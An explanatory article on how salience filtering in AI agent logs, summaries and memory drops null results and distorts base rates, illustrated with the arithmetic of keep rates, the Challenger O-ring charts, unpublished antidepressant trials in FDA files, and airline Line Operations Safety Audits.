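# Salience filtering and the loss of null results in AI memory and logs

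## What a salience filter is and what is lost when nothing happened

Salience filtering means keeping a record of the events that look important and dropping the rest. It has become a concern in AI because systems now work on a single task for hours or days and produce much of the record themselves. They write notes and summaries of their progress, while the software around them logs their actions. Checks that found no fault, failed experiments and routine runs are the easiest to leave out. People who later use the record to learn how often something goes wrong, or what normal behaviour looks like, are then reasoning from a selected sample, often without knowing it.

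The problem is much older than AI, and the best evidence on it comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Few studies of AI systems directly test the loss of uneventful outcomes, so much of what we can say about these systems is inferred from the arithmetic of selection and should be kept separate from measured results.

### Agents and their records

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in many steps, using tools and choosing each next step based on the results. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool may be a web search, a command that runs a program's tests, or a request to open a file.

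A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for a September 2026 model, lists a window of one million tokens.

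That is as much text as several long novels, and agents still exceed it. A trace is the full step-by-step record of one run, including tool calls and their results. OpenAI's manual page *Tracing* describes the trace of a single turn in which one agent handed parts of a job to two others. The turn lasted 97 seconds and used 11 model responses, 10 tool calls and 252,468 tokens. An hour at that pace would use more than nine million tokens.

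A person or program therefore has to shorten the record. Space is limited, and Anthropic also reports that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, which developers call context rot. Every further step costs money in proportion to the text the model must process again, and human readers have little patience for long records. The usual remedies are notes that the agent saves outside the window and compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a working session with a summary so that the session fits.

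*Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes a test in which an agent read eight review documents on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in all, and the software compacted the session. The summary was about 2,783 tokens long, less than one per cent of what the agent had read. He searched it for six details and found all three facts central to the task but none of the three figures from appendix tables. He had chosen the details with that outcome in mind, so the test shows what kind of detail can be lost but doesn't measure a general rate of loss. Anthropic warns developers that heavy compaction can remove details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". This happens because the filter has to select details by importance when it writes the summary, before the reader's question is known.

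### Null results, uneventful outcomes and keep rates

A null result is an outcome in which a check, test or experiment found no effect, no problem or no improvement. Uneventful outcomes include null results and routine operation in which nothing notable happened, such as a nightly backup that ran on time.

A salience filter is any rule, score, prompt or habit that keeps events considered notable and drops the rest. Some filters are explicit, such as the importance scores that many agent memory systems use to select what to store or retrieve. Others are harder to recognise as filters, such as an instruction to summarise the key points or a developer's habit of saving the log only when a run crashes.

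The keep rate is the probability that an event of a given kind is still in the record after filtering. A base rate is how often something happens among all the occasions on which it could have happened. A baseline is a description of normal behaviour used for comparison with later behaviour. Base rates and baselines both depend on the uneventful cases, so a salience filter tends to distort them. Both are needed by an AI system's overseer, the person, organisation or monitoring system that judges it from its records.

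Suppose now that N events occur and that a share p of them is notable. The filter keeps notable events at rate k1 and uneventful ones at rate k0. On average the record will hold N·p·k1 notable events and N·(1−p)·k0 uneventful ones. N cancels, and the share of notable events in the record is

p·k1 / (p·k1 + (1−p)·k0)

If 20 of 1,000 checks find an anomaly, p is 2%. A filter that keeps 90% of anomalies (k1 = 0.9) and 5% of clean checks (k0 = 0.05) leaves a record of 18 anomalies and 49 clean checks. Anomalies then make up 18 of the 67 recorded checks, or 27%.

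The formula is easier to think with in terms of odds. The true odds of an anomaly are 20 to 980, the odds in the record are 18 to 49, and the second figure is the first multiplied by k1/k0, which here is 18. Only this ratio matters to the apparent share. A filter that threw away 95% of everything, anomalies included, would leave the share at 2% on average and merely make it noisier. The damage comes from treating the two kinds of event differently, and it grows quickly:

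| Keep rate for clean checks (k0), with k1 = 0.9 | Anomalies in the record | Clean checks in the record | Apparent anomaly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 490 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A biased record can still show trends, but only while the filter stays the same. If the real number of anomalies doubles to 40, the record will show 36 anomalies and 48 clean checks, an apparent anomaly rate of 43%. If the system stays the same but a new summary prompt halves the keep rate for clean checks to 0.025, the apparent rate goes to 42%. From the proportions in the record alone, an overseer could hardly tell whether the system had become twice as faulty or the summary had started to omit more clean checks.

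### Undoing the filter

If the keep rates are known, dividing each count by its keep rate estimates the original count. Here, 18/0.9 gives 20 anomalies and 49/0.05 gives 980 clean checks. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

If an event has probability π of surviving the filter, it is counted as 1/π when it survives and as zero when it does not. On average it contributes π × (1/π) = 1, whatever the value of π, so the weighted total matches the true total on average. Any single estimate can still be off, and the error tends to be larger when fewer events survive. If the filter keeps or drops each clean check independently, the estimate of 980 has a standard deviation of √(980 × 0.95/0.05), or about 136. That is tolerable in this example,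 since an error of one standard deviation in either direction keeps the estimated anomaly rate between about 1.8% and 2.3%.

Survey statisticians can use the method because they set the selection probabilities before they draw the sample. When a language model is asked for the important parts of a session, nobody knows the probability that it will mention the fourteenth clean test, so the record fits almost any underlying rate of anomalies. A record of 18 anomalies and 49 clean checks implies a true anomaly rate of 27% if the filter is equally likely to keep either kind, 2% if it is 18 times as likely to keep an anomaly, and 0.4% if it is 100 times as likely.

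Knowing the average keep rate lets a reader estimate how many clean checks were run, but not what they covered. If half of the 980 clean checks were of a program's payment code and half were of its login code, and the filter kept a tenth of the payment checks and none of the login checks, the log would hold 49 clean checks, an average keep rate of 0.05. Dividing 49 by 0.05 gives the correct total of 980, but because all 49 are payment checks, the estimate would count all 980 as payment checks when half were of the login code.

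When k0 is zero, the method fails because it requires dividing zero by zero. The record is the same whether there were ten clean checks or ten million. A separate count of how many checks ran would make the estimate possible. For example, if 1,000 checks ran and 20 found anomalies, 980 were clean. This count takes almost no effort to keep, but nobody can reconstruct it later from the remaining entries.

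### Which way the record leans

In the example so far, the filter made things look worse than they were because of what counted as salient. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 700. If its log keeps 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, it will hold 270 failures and 70 successes, and the agent will seem to succeed 21% of the time. If the log instead keeps 10% of the failures and 90% of the successes, it will hold 30 failures and 630 successes, and the same agent will seem to succeed 95% of the time.

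Security logs and incident reports lean towards failures because their readers want to hear about them. Collections of worked examples favour successes instead. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), a paper on agents that manage mobile networks, notes that a success bias can arise when an agent's memory preferentially stores or retrieves successful outcomes. Published research has also long favoured successes through selective reporting, which means choosing which results to report by how they turned out.

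Losing null results can therefore bias a record in either direction. Dropping clean security checks makes a system look more dangerous than it is, while dropping failed experiments makes a treatment or method look better than it is. Correcting for a filter, even roughly, requires knowing what its designer, or the model that wrote the summary, treated as worth keeping.

Filtering also makes it hard to tell whether a component with no entry passed its check or was never checked. In a complete log, every check leaves an entry, so a missing entry means that no check took place. Once the log is filtered, a missing entry is almost no evidence either way. Suppose an agent had an even chance of checking a given component, and its log keeps entries at the rates in the first example. A check then leaves an entry only 6.7% of the time, so a reader who finds no entry should lower the probability that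 the check took place from 50% to about 48%.

Some software does keep the two cases apart. In OpenAI's traces, a blank token count means the count is unknown, and the manual warns against reading it as zero. Tool-result clearing, which He compares with compaction, deletes the bulky output of an old tool call but keeps the record that the agent made the call. An agent that resumes work after clearing can still see that it ran a test but not how the test came out, though it can often run the test again.

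### The O-ring data before the Challenger launch

The best-known case of a chart that left out uneventful outcomes involves the Space Shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against hot gas. On 28 January 1986, a joint in the right-hand booster failed soon after launch, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, estimated that the joints were at 31 degrees Fahrenheit at launch. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees.

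Managers and engineers from NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had discussed the cold the evening before. They knew that O-rings had come back from several earlier flights with erosion or soot. According to the Commission, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with such damage and left out the flights without it. Damage in the field joints, which connect the booster segments, had occurred at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. Four of these launches were cool and three were warm, and the Commission agreed that nothing in this distribution looked irregular.

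The Presidential Commission showed what was missing by printing a chart of only the damaged flights alongside a chart of all the flights. The second chart adds 17 points, all at 66 degrees or above.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with no recorded field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 3 of 20 |

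The managers' comparison had a keep rate of one for damaged flights and zero for undamaged ones. Such a filter hides how often damage occurs. It also hides whether damage depends on other factors, such as temperature, because the evidence that warm launches were mostly safe consists entirely of warm launches without damage. The filter applied only when people chose which flights to compare. NASA still had a complete list of its launches, so the Commission could put the missing points back.

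One weakness of the restored comparison is that it covers only field joints. The O-rings at the rocket nozzles also suffered damage on many warm flights, and with those included, the Commission's flight-by-flight table shows some damage on 10 of the 20 warm launches. Another weakness is that a change in leak testing, rather than cold, might explain the field-joint damage. From February 1984, NASA tested the field joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which tended to blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the O-rings. Field joints suffered damage on one of the nine flights before that change and on six of the fifteen after it, and all four cold launches came after it.

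The pattern holds despite this objection. Among those fifteen flights, all four cold launches had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 91 chance that the four coldest launches were all among the six damaged ones. The Commission wrote that damage becomes almost a certainty below 65 degrees, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four flights. But nobody could have evaluated the rival explanation, or any other, without the flights that had no damage.

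The shuttle's fourth mission should not be counted among the 17 undamaged flights, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect the joints. The Commission's count of 20 warm flights still includes it. Leaving it out makes little difference here, changing the share of flights with damage from 3 of 20 to 3 of 19. The Commission's table does at least mark the mission "Unknown: hardware lost at sea" instead of using the dash it uses for undamaged flights, so a reader can see that its joints never passed an inspection.

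Testimony to the Presidential Commission suggests how the incomplete comparison influenced people. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol, recalled that NASA had found the temperature data inconclusive because the next worst leak of hot gas past a seal of this type had come at about the highest launch temperature. McDonald accepted that this was true. One bad launch in the cold and one in the heat look like evenly balanced evidence, but not when they are compared with the totals of four cold launches and twenty warm ones.

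The Challenger disaster should not be blamed on a chart. The Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems, Thiokol's initial written advice against launching below 53 degrees, or its engineers' continued opposition after their managers changed position.

Part of that ignorance came from earlier filtering. After the launch at 53 degrees in January 1985, an 18-page briefing stated that low temperature made leaks past the seals more likely. For the top-level review, NASA cut the briefing to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The rule for tracking anomalies also required follow-up only for those outside previous experience, so O-ring erosion no longer counted as notable once it had happened often enough. The filter dropped these failures because they had become routine, and the Presidential Commission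 judged that this allowed major problems to vanish from the reporting system.

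## Antidepressant trials: how unpublished null results were recovered

The Challenger commission could add back the missing flights because NASA had a list of every launch, but readers of medical journals usually had no such list of experiments. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish studies that found an effect, while many that found none stay with the researchers who ran them or the company that paid for them. Antidepressants are the best-documented case because a government agency held the results of the trials that journals never published.

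### The file drawer

Robert Rosenthal's *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979) gave the problem its usual name. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If 100 teams test a treatment that does nothing, about five of them will get a significant result by chance. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals publish those five studies and the other 95 stay in file drawers.

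Nobody can count the contents of other people's drawers, so Rosenthal tried to put a limit on the damage by asking how many hidden studies, averaging no effect, it would take to cancel the published ones. A z-score expresses a study's result as the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero. If k published studies have z-scores that add up to S, adding X hidden studies with an average score of zero gives a combined score of S/√(k + X). Setting this equal to 1.645, the 5% threshold for an effect in one direction, gives

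X = (S/1.645)² − k

A published finding can be false even when X is implausibly large, because the formula assumes that the hidden studies' scores average zero. If journals have already published the studies with the highest scores, the rest average slightly below zero. Suppose researchers run 2,000 studies of a useless treatment and journals publish the 100 that significantly favour it. The published z-scores will average about 2.06, and the formula gives an X of about 15,600. But the 1,900 unpublished studies average about −0.11, which is enough to cancel the published ones.

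### What the FDA's files held

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, with a protocol that fixes the main outcome and method of analysis in advance. It must later submit the results of that analysis and the raw data, which the FDA's own statisticians check. A company therefore can't quietly drop a disappointing trial or switch to a more flattering outcome.

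In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, and Rosenthal was a co-author. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients.

The team then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, then asked the manufacturers, sending certified letters with a deadline as a last resort. They matched articles to trials by details such as the drug, the doses, the number of patients and the name of the lead investigator. Few articles stated their main outcome, so the team used the comparison each article presented first.

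| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, conflicting with the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials include those with no significant result on the main outcome but significant results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

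Non-publication explains only about half of that difference. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, which alone would have raised the positive share from 51% to 73%. The rest of the rise came from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Nine left out the non-significant main result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable finding.

Dividing by keep rates, the correction from the previous section, can't undo this second kind of distortion. Someone who knew that journals published 39% of the unsuccessful trials would still find only three reported as unsuccessful, and would estimate a total of about eight instead of the actual 36.

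Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, calculated as the difference between average outcomes on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Researchers conventionally consider 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA files, so the published figure was about a third too high. For the published trials alone, the average in the FDA's data was 0.37. Unpublished trials thus account for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and differences between the articles and the files for the other 0.04.

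Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the team combined all the trials of each drug, so these results don't show that antidepressants fail, although *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) quotes a news headline that began "Antidepressants May Not Work". The team couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them. They also excluded articles covering several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in such articles.

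### The newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA files covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the agency had again judged half of the trials positive. A trial counted as transparently reported if its published conclusion agreed with the FDA's. All 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%) met that standard. For the older drugs, the update lists 4 of 37 negative trials (11%) as transparently reported, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study.

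The average effect size for the newer drugs was 0.24 in the FDA files and 0.29 in the journals. The inflation in the journals had therefore halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. As a percentage of the FDA effect size, it fell less, from about 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect.

The remaining gap of 0.05 is uncertain. *An Update on Reporting Bias in the Antidepressant Literature*, an earlier conference version by Turner, Alavi and colleagues, found that it was not statistically significant. When the 2022 team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave 0.33. This second check offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results.

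The averages also conceal a sharp split between the drugs:

| Drug | Year of approval | Negative trials | Transparently reported | Inflation of effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | 2008 | 5 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Vilazodone | 2011 | 5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Levomilnacipran | 2013 | 1 | 1 | About 0 |
| Vortioxetine | 2013 | 4 | 4 | About 0 |

Six of the eight trials that fell short, including all five for vilazodone, were unpublished. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and reported a significant benefit. The pooled analysis had switched to a different method of handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the results in the FDA files, the effect was 0.10 and not significant. The article disclosed only on the fifth page of its results section that neither trial had succeeded alone.

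### A list made before the results

Researchers could recover the null results because the FDA learned of each trial before anyone knew its outcome. A list compiled afterwards can omit failures for the same reasons that journals do. The agency also kept the list itself, so a company could not later remove an entry.

The FDA had the trial results as well as the list of trials. With only the list, the team could have counted the missing trials but not worked out how omitting them changed the effect size. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, faced this problem with 163 antidepressant trials from a public registry. A large collection of published and unpublished trial data contained results for only 23% of them. Estimating the effect of the rest required assuming that they resembled the few unpublished trials with known results.

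Funders can hold a similar list because they approve studies before the work begins. *When psychiatry does not learn* describes an analysis by Driessen and colleagues of 55 trials of psychological treatments for depression, all funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Nearly a quarter were unpublished, and adding the unpublished results that the team could obtain cut the estimated benefit by 25%. No drug company had a product at stake in these treatments, so commercial motives can't fully explain publication bias. Sparks points out that researchers rarely build careers by showing what does not work, which gives them a reason of their own not to write up a failed trial.

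But a complete list did not prevent the bias. The FDA had one throughout the years in which 33 of the 36 unsuccessful trials of older antidepressants went unpublished or appeared as successes. Few outsiders could notice, and for eight of the 12 drugs Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Did trial registration reduce the bias?

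Public registries make such a list visible to everyone. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005 many leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a public database of results.

The timing fits the improvement in antidepressant reporting, and at first sight the individual trials do too. The 2022 paper gives registry numbers for eight of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs. Companies transparently reported six of those eight, but only one of the seven without a number.

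This comparison is weak because five of the seven unregistered trials tested vilazodone. A company's decisions about its own trials are not independent of one another, so the evidence is closer to four cases than to fifteen. The sponsor's habits or growing scrutiny of the industry could have produced the same pattern. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable that the new rules played a major part, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of the improvement anyway. Registration was not sufficient, since both trials in the pooled desvenlafaxine article had registry numbers.

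Trials of other drugs give some evidence on whether the 2007 FDA Amendments Act improved reporting. Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome reporting*, examined 183 trials of heart and diabetes drugs. After the law, the share of trials that were published rose from 89% to 97%, and the share of published trials that agreed with the FDA's judgment rose from 84% to 97%. But the share of trials that the FDA judged positive also rose, from 76% to 91%, so companies had fewer unfavorable results to withhold.

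Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined how results cluster around the 5% significance threshold. In trials that sponsors registered only after the start, the number of main results jumped just on the significant side of the threshold. This suggests that researchers had adjusted their analyses or withheld results that narrowly missed significance. Trials registered on time showed no jump, and the difference remained after accounting for differences between sponsors. Oostrom found that psychiatric drugs look about 49% more effective when their own manufacturer sponsors the trial, and that this advantage was smaller among registered trials and after the journals' rule took effect.

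Neither study could randomly assign trials to early or late registration, and careful researchers may be more likely to register on time. Decker and Ottaviani also cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias. Registration probably helped, but we can't tell how much from the antidepressant data alone.

### When a null result is informative

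A null result counts against a treatment only if the study could have detected the effect. Three of the five unpublished vilazodone trials included a third group of patients who took an established antidepressant, either fluoxetine or citalopram. *Vilazodone*, by FDA staff (Laughren, Gobburu and colleagues, 2011), reports that the established drug did no better than placebo in any of the three. These trials lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect the effect of a drug known to work, so they reveal little about vilazodone. The other two trials had no group taking an established drug, and Laughren and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as evidence against vilazodone.

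Leaving out trials in which the established drug also failed can create a bias of its own, though a company might see that failure as a reason not to publish. The new drug and the established one share a placebo group. If that group happens to improve unusually well, both drugs will look ineffective. Excluding the trial removes a result that chance turned against the drugs, while results that chance turned in their favor stay in. Publishing the trial with the established drug's result lets readers judge for themselves. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, 8-Week Study of Vilazodone, a Serotonergic Agent* (Khan, Cutler and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the two successful vilazodone trials. It mentions the five earlier trials and the failure of the established drugs, but gives no effect sizes for those trials, so a reader could not include them in an average.

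Sensitivity also depends on the number of patients. The typical trial of the older antidepressants had about 150. If half of them take a drug with a true effect size of 0.31, the trial has about a 48% chance of a significant result. A trial of this size would give a null result about 52% of the time for that drug and 95% of the time for a useless one, so a single null result raises the odds that the drug is useless by a factor of only 1.8. Khan and colleagues planned for 470 patients, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. A null result from a trial of that size would have raised the odds by a factor of 9.5.

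By this arithmetic, drugs that work modestly should fail in about half of their small trials, which is close to the failure rate in the FDA's files for the older antidepressants. Most of the missing trials were therefore weak evidence individually, but together they helped lower the estimated benefit of a whole class of drugs from 0.41 to 0.31.

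## Line Operations Safety Audits: observing flights on which nothing went wrong

In the early 1990s, airlines had no record of ordinary flights comparable to the US drug regulator's files on antidepressant trials. They knew how many flights had landed safely, but not how the pilots had dealt with problems along the way. A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) creates that record by placing trained observers in the cockpit on scheduled flights. The observers note the problems the crew meets and how the crew handles them, even when the problems have no consequences.

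### What accident and incident records leave out

Accidents are too rare to show how crews normally perform. Airlines had 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one for every 760,000 flights, according to industry figures in TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). Investigators may find that the crew of a crashed aircraft skipped a checklist item. To judge how much that mattered, they need to know how many crews skip the same item and land safely, which they can't learn from the wreckage.

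The 2002 manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, published by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), compares an accident investigation to an autopsy, which identifies a disease without showing how common it is.

Voluntary reports from pilots cover many more events, including near misses, but they can't give a rate, because the number of reports also depends on what pilots notice and are willing to disclose. Pilots leave some events unreported because they fear punishment, and others because the behavior has become habit. ICAO describes how crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures. Once everyone uses a shortcut, it no longer looks like a deviation and nobody reports it. NASA stopped seeing O-ring erosion as a deviation in much the same way.

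Airlines also send examiners on ordinary flights to check their pilots, but pilots tend to follow procedures strictly during these line checks. ICAO's *Monitoring Safety During Normal ATS Operations* (2003) puts the share of unsatisfactory checks below 1%.

### How the audits began

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using what they had learned in a new course on crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide the work and check one another. Simulator sessions and line checks could not show this, so Delta turned to researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, who had begun work in 1991 on observing normal flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that a joint team observed more than 450 flights within three months.

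The early audits rated teamwork. In 1996, at Continental Airlines, the researchers also began to record the problems crews faced and the mistakes they made. ICAO endorsed the method in 1999. In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had funded the research, issued its own guide, *Line Operations Safety Audits*. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that by 2013 the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that runs audits for airlines, had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines.

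### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

Observers classify what they see using the threat and error management model, which Merritt and Klinect (2006) explain in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*. A threat is an event outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex and needs their attention, such as a storm or a fuelling mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from their own or the airline's intentions. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin.

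For example, a faded sign (a threat) may confuse a crew into turning onto the wrong runway (an error), which puts the aircraft where another may be about to land (an undesired state). The observer records how far the chain went and what the crew did at each step. In Merritt and Klinect's data, about 70% of the undesired states came from chains that started later, without a mishandled threat.

### One audit, step by step

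An audit starts with the airline's managers and the pilots' union signing an agreement to keep observations confidential and not use them to discipline pilots. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to work with an airline that has no such agreement.

The FAA advises planners to sample each fleet roughly in proportion to its share of the airline's daily departures, with at least 50 observations per fleet. If something happens on 5% of flights, there is about an 8% chance that a sample of 50 will not include it. Planners and observers choose flights before departure, so the outcome of a flight can't affect whether it enters the record. Trial registration and random sampling of an AI agent's traces have the same advantage.

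Managers and the union each list people they would trust as observers, then recruit from the names on both lists. Most are pilots from the airline, and a few are outsiders who have worked on audits elsewhere. They train for about five days, including practice flights and a session to make their coding consistent.

On the day, the observer asks the crew for permission. If the crew refuses, the observer finds another flight without asking why. Otherwise the observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, takes brief notes and intervenes only if the flight is in immediate danger. The form has no space for names, dates or flight numbers.

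Writing up one flight often takes three or four hours, so the Collaborative tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. The standard form requires a written account of every phase of the flight, including what the crew did well, so even an uneventful flight produces an entry. Separate worksheets list each threat, error and undesired state, with the crew's response and the outcome. ICAO instructs observers to record errors even when they have no consequences.

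Analysts check that the coding matches the written accounts. A panel from the airline and the union then compares the recorded errors with the airline's procedures and deletes any that don't belong, such as a pilot's failure to make an announcement that no procedure requires. The analysts wait until the panel has finished before they count errors and draw up a list of "targets for enhancement". The airline decides what to change, tells its pilots and ideally repeats the audit after about three years.

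### What observers found on normal flights

Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 observations from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 19,053 threats and 13,675 errors, or about four threats and three errors per flight. About 80% of flights had at least one error. Roughly a quarter of the errors led to another error or an undesired state, and the rest had no consequence. A third of flights entered an undesired state. If that share still holds, about 250,000 flights enter an undesired state for every accident.

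Recording the problems that crews handled well changes which problems look hardest:

| Type of threat | Share of all threats | Share that crews mishandled | Approximate number mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, such as late changes | About 25% | 12% | 570 |
| Bad weather | About 25% | 11% | 520 |
| Aircraft malfunctions | About 13% | 13% | 320 |

A file containing only mishandled threats would make air traffic control look nearly twice as difficult for crews as malfunctions. In the full record, crews cope about equally well with both. Air traffic control causes more trouble because it generates more threats, so reducing the number of late changes may help more than extra training in handling them.

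The full record shows that errors in handling the aircraft or its automation were more likely to have consequences than procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item. Procedural errors made up half of all errors but slightly less than a quarter of those with consequences. Handling errors made up a third of all errors and three quarters of the consequential ones. By these rounded figures, more than half of handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors.

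A harmless outcome did not always mean that the crew had dealt with the error. Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of errors, but only 25% of errors had consequences, so at least 20% of all errors caused no harm even though the crew did nothing about them.

Unstable approaches show how such luck can mislead pilots. An approach is unstable when, close to the ground, the aircraft is too fast, too slow, descending too quickly or off the correct path. According to Werfelman, 4% of flights in the Collaborative's archive in 2013 had an unstable approach. Crews abandoned only 3% of these approaches. 87% ended in an uneventful landing, and in the other 10% the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline. Crews that continued therefore had about a nine in ten chance of an uneventful landing, so pilots come to believe that continuing is safe.

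Averages also hide large differences between airlines. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared three airlines. Crews at one made 0.86 errors per flight, of which 18% had consequences. Crews at another made 2.5 errors per flight, but crews or systems contained most of them, and 7% had consequences. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.15 and 0.18 consequential errors per flight, so the two airlines would have looked almost the same in a record that left out harmless errors.

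### What airlines changed

The ICAO manual describes one airline from 1996 to 1998, drawing on observations of 100 flights. Observers recorded errors on 74% of them, and 85% of the errors had no consequence. The airline set up committees on checklists and unstable approaches. It revised its checklists, trained crews in managing errors and replaced its standard of a "perfect approach" with defined tolerances.

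| Measure | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that crews caught and corrected | 15% | 55% |
| Checklist errors | 25% | 15% |
| Approaches that failed the stability criteria | 34.2% | 13.1% |

These results come from a small sample with no comparison group, so other changes at the airline could explain some of the improvement. The result for approaches is the most convincing, because observers used stricter criteria in the second audit, which should have raised the failure rate, and the airline's flight recorders showed a similar decline. The rise in corrected errors has no such support, and it depends on observers having judged errors the same way in two audits two years apart.

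Continental learned from its 1996 audit that it had no clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach. It gave all its pilots a one-day course on threats and errors, and in a second audit in 2000, 70% fewer approaches failed to meet the criteria. Helmreich and colleagues report that other airlines responded to their audits with leadership training for captains and special qualifications for difficult foreign airports.

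Knowing how many crews get something right also helps an airline decide what to fix. If 5% of crews miss a required announcement during landing, the FAA suggests looking at those crews. If 50% miss it, the problem is probably the procedure.

Airlines may collect audit data and still not act on it. James Klinect, who ran the Collaborative, told a safety conference in 2013 that airlines often pass audit results to departments already busy with the latest crisis. He saw "no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data" and recommended a separate review board made up mainly of working pilots.

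### Flight-data monitoring

Recorders on an airliner store measurements such as speed and altitude throughout a flight. In flight-data monitoring, software searches these recordings for exceedances, moments when a measurement passes a preset limit. This is a salience filter, but a better one than voluntary reporting because its rule is explicit and applies to every recorded flight. The airline also knows how many flights it searched, so it can calculate a true rate of exceedances.

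ICAO says recorded flight data show what happened but not why, so they can't explain that rate. A recording may show that an aircraft approached too fast, but not that a controller had asked for the speed or that the second pilot had failed to speak up.

A list of exceedances also doesn't show differences between flights that stayed within the limits. Neither a crew that stayed one knot below a speed limit nor a crew that flew exactly as planned leaves an entry. If the airline keeps the full recordings, an analyst can compare the flights later. New software may make this easier. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) expects machine learning and growing volumes of data to improve prediction and the understanding of operations.

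The two methods work well together. An audit might reveal that many approaches are unstable and help explain why. The airline can then set new limits and, until the next audit, use its recorders to track whether crews keep to them.

### The effect of being observed

Pilots who know they are being watched may give what the FAA calls an "angel" performance. The promises of anonymity and no punishment are meant to prevent this, and ICAO reported that none of the first 6,000 observations had been used to discipline a pilot. The promise of no punishment may not reassure everyone, though. Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for the French aviation authority, object that it does not clearly cover deliberate rule-breaking.

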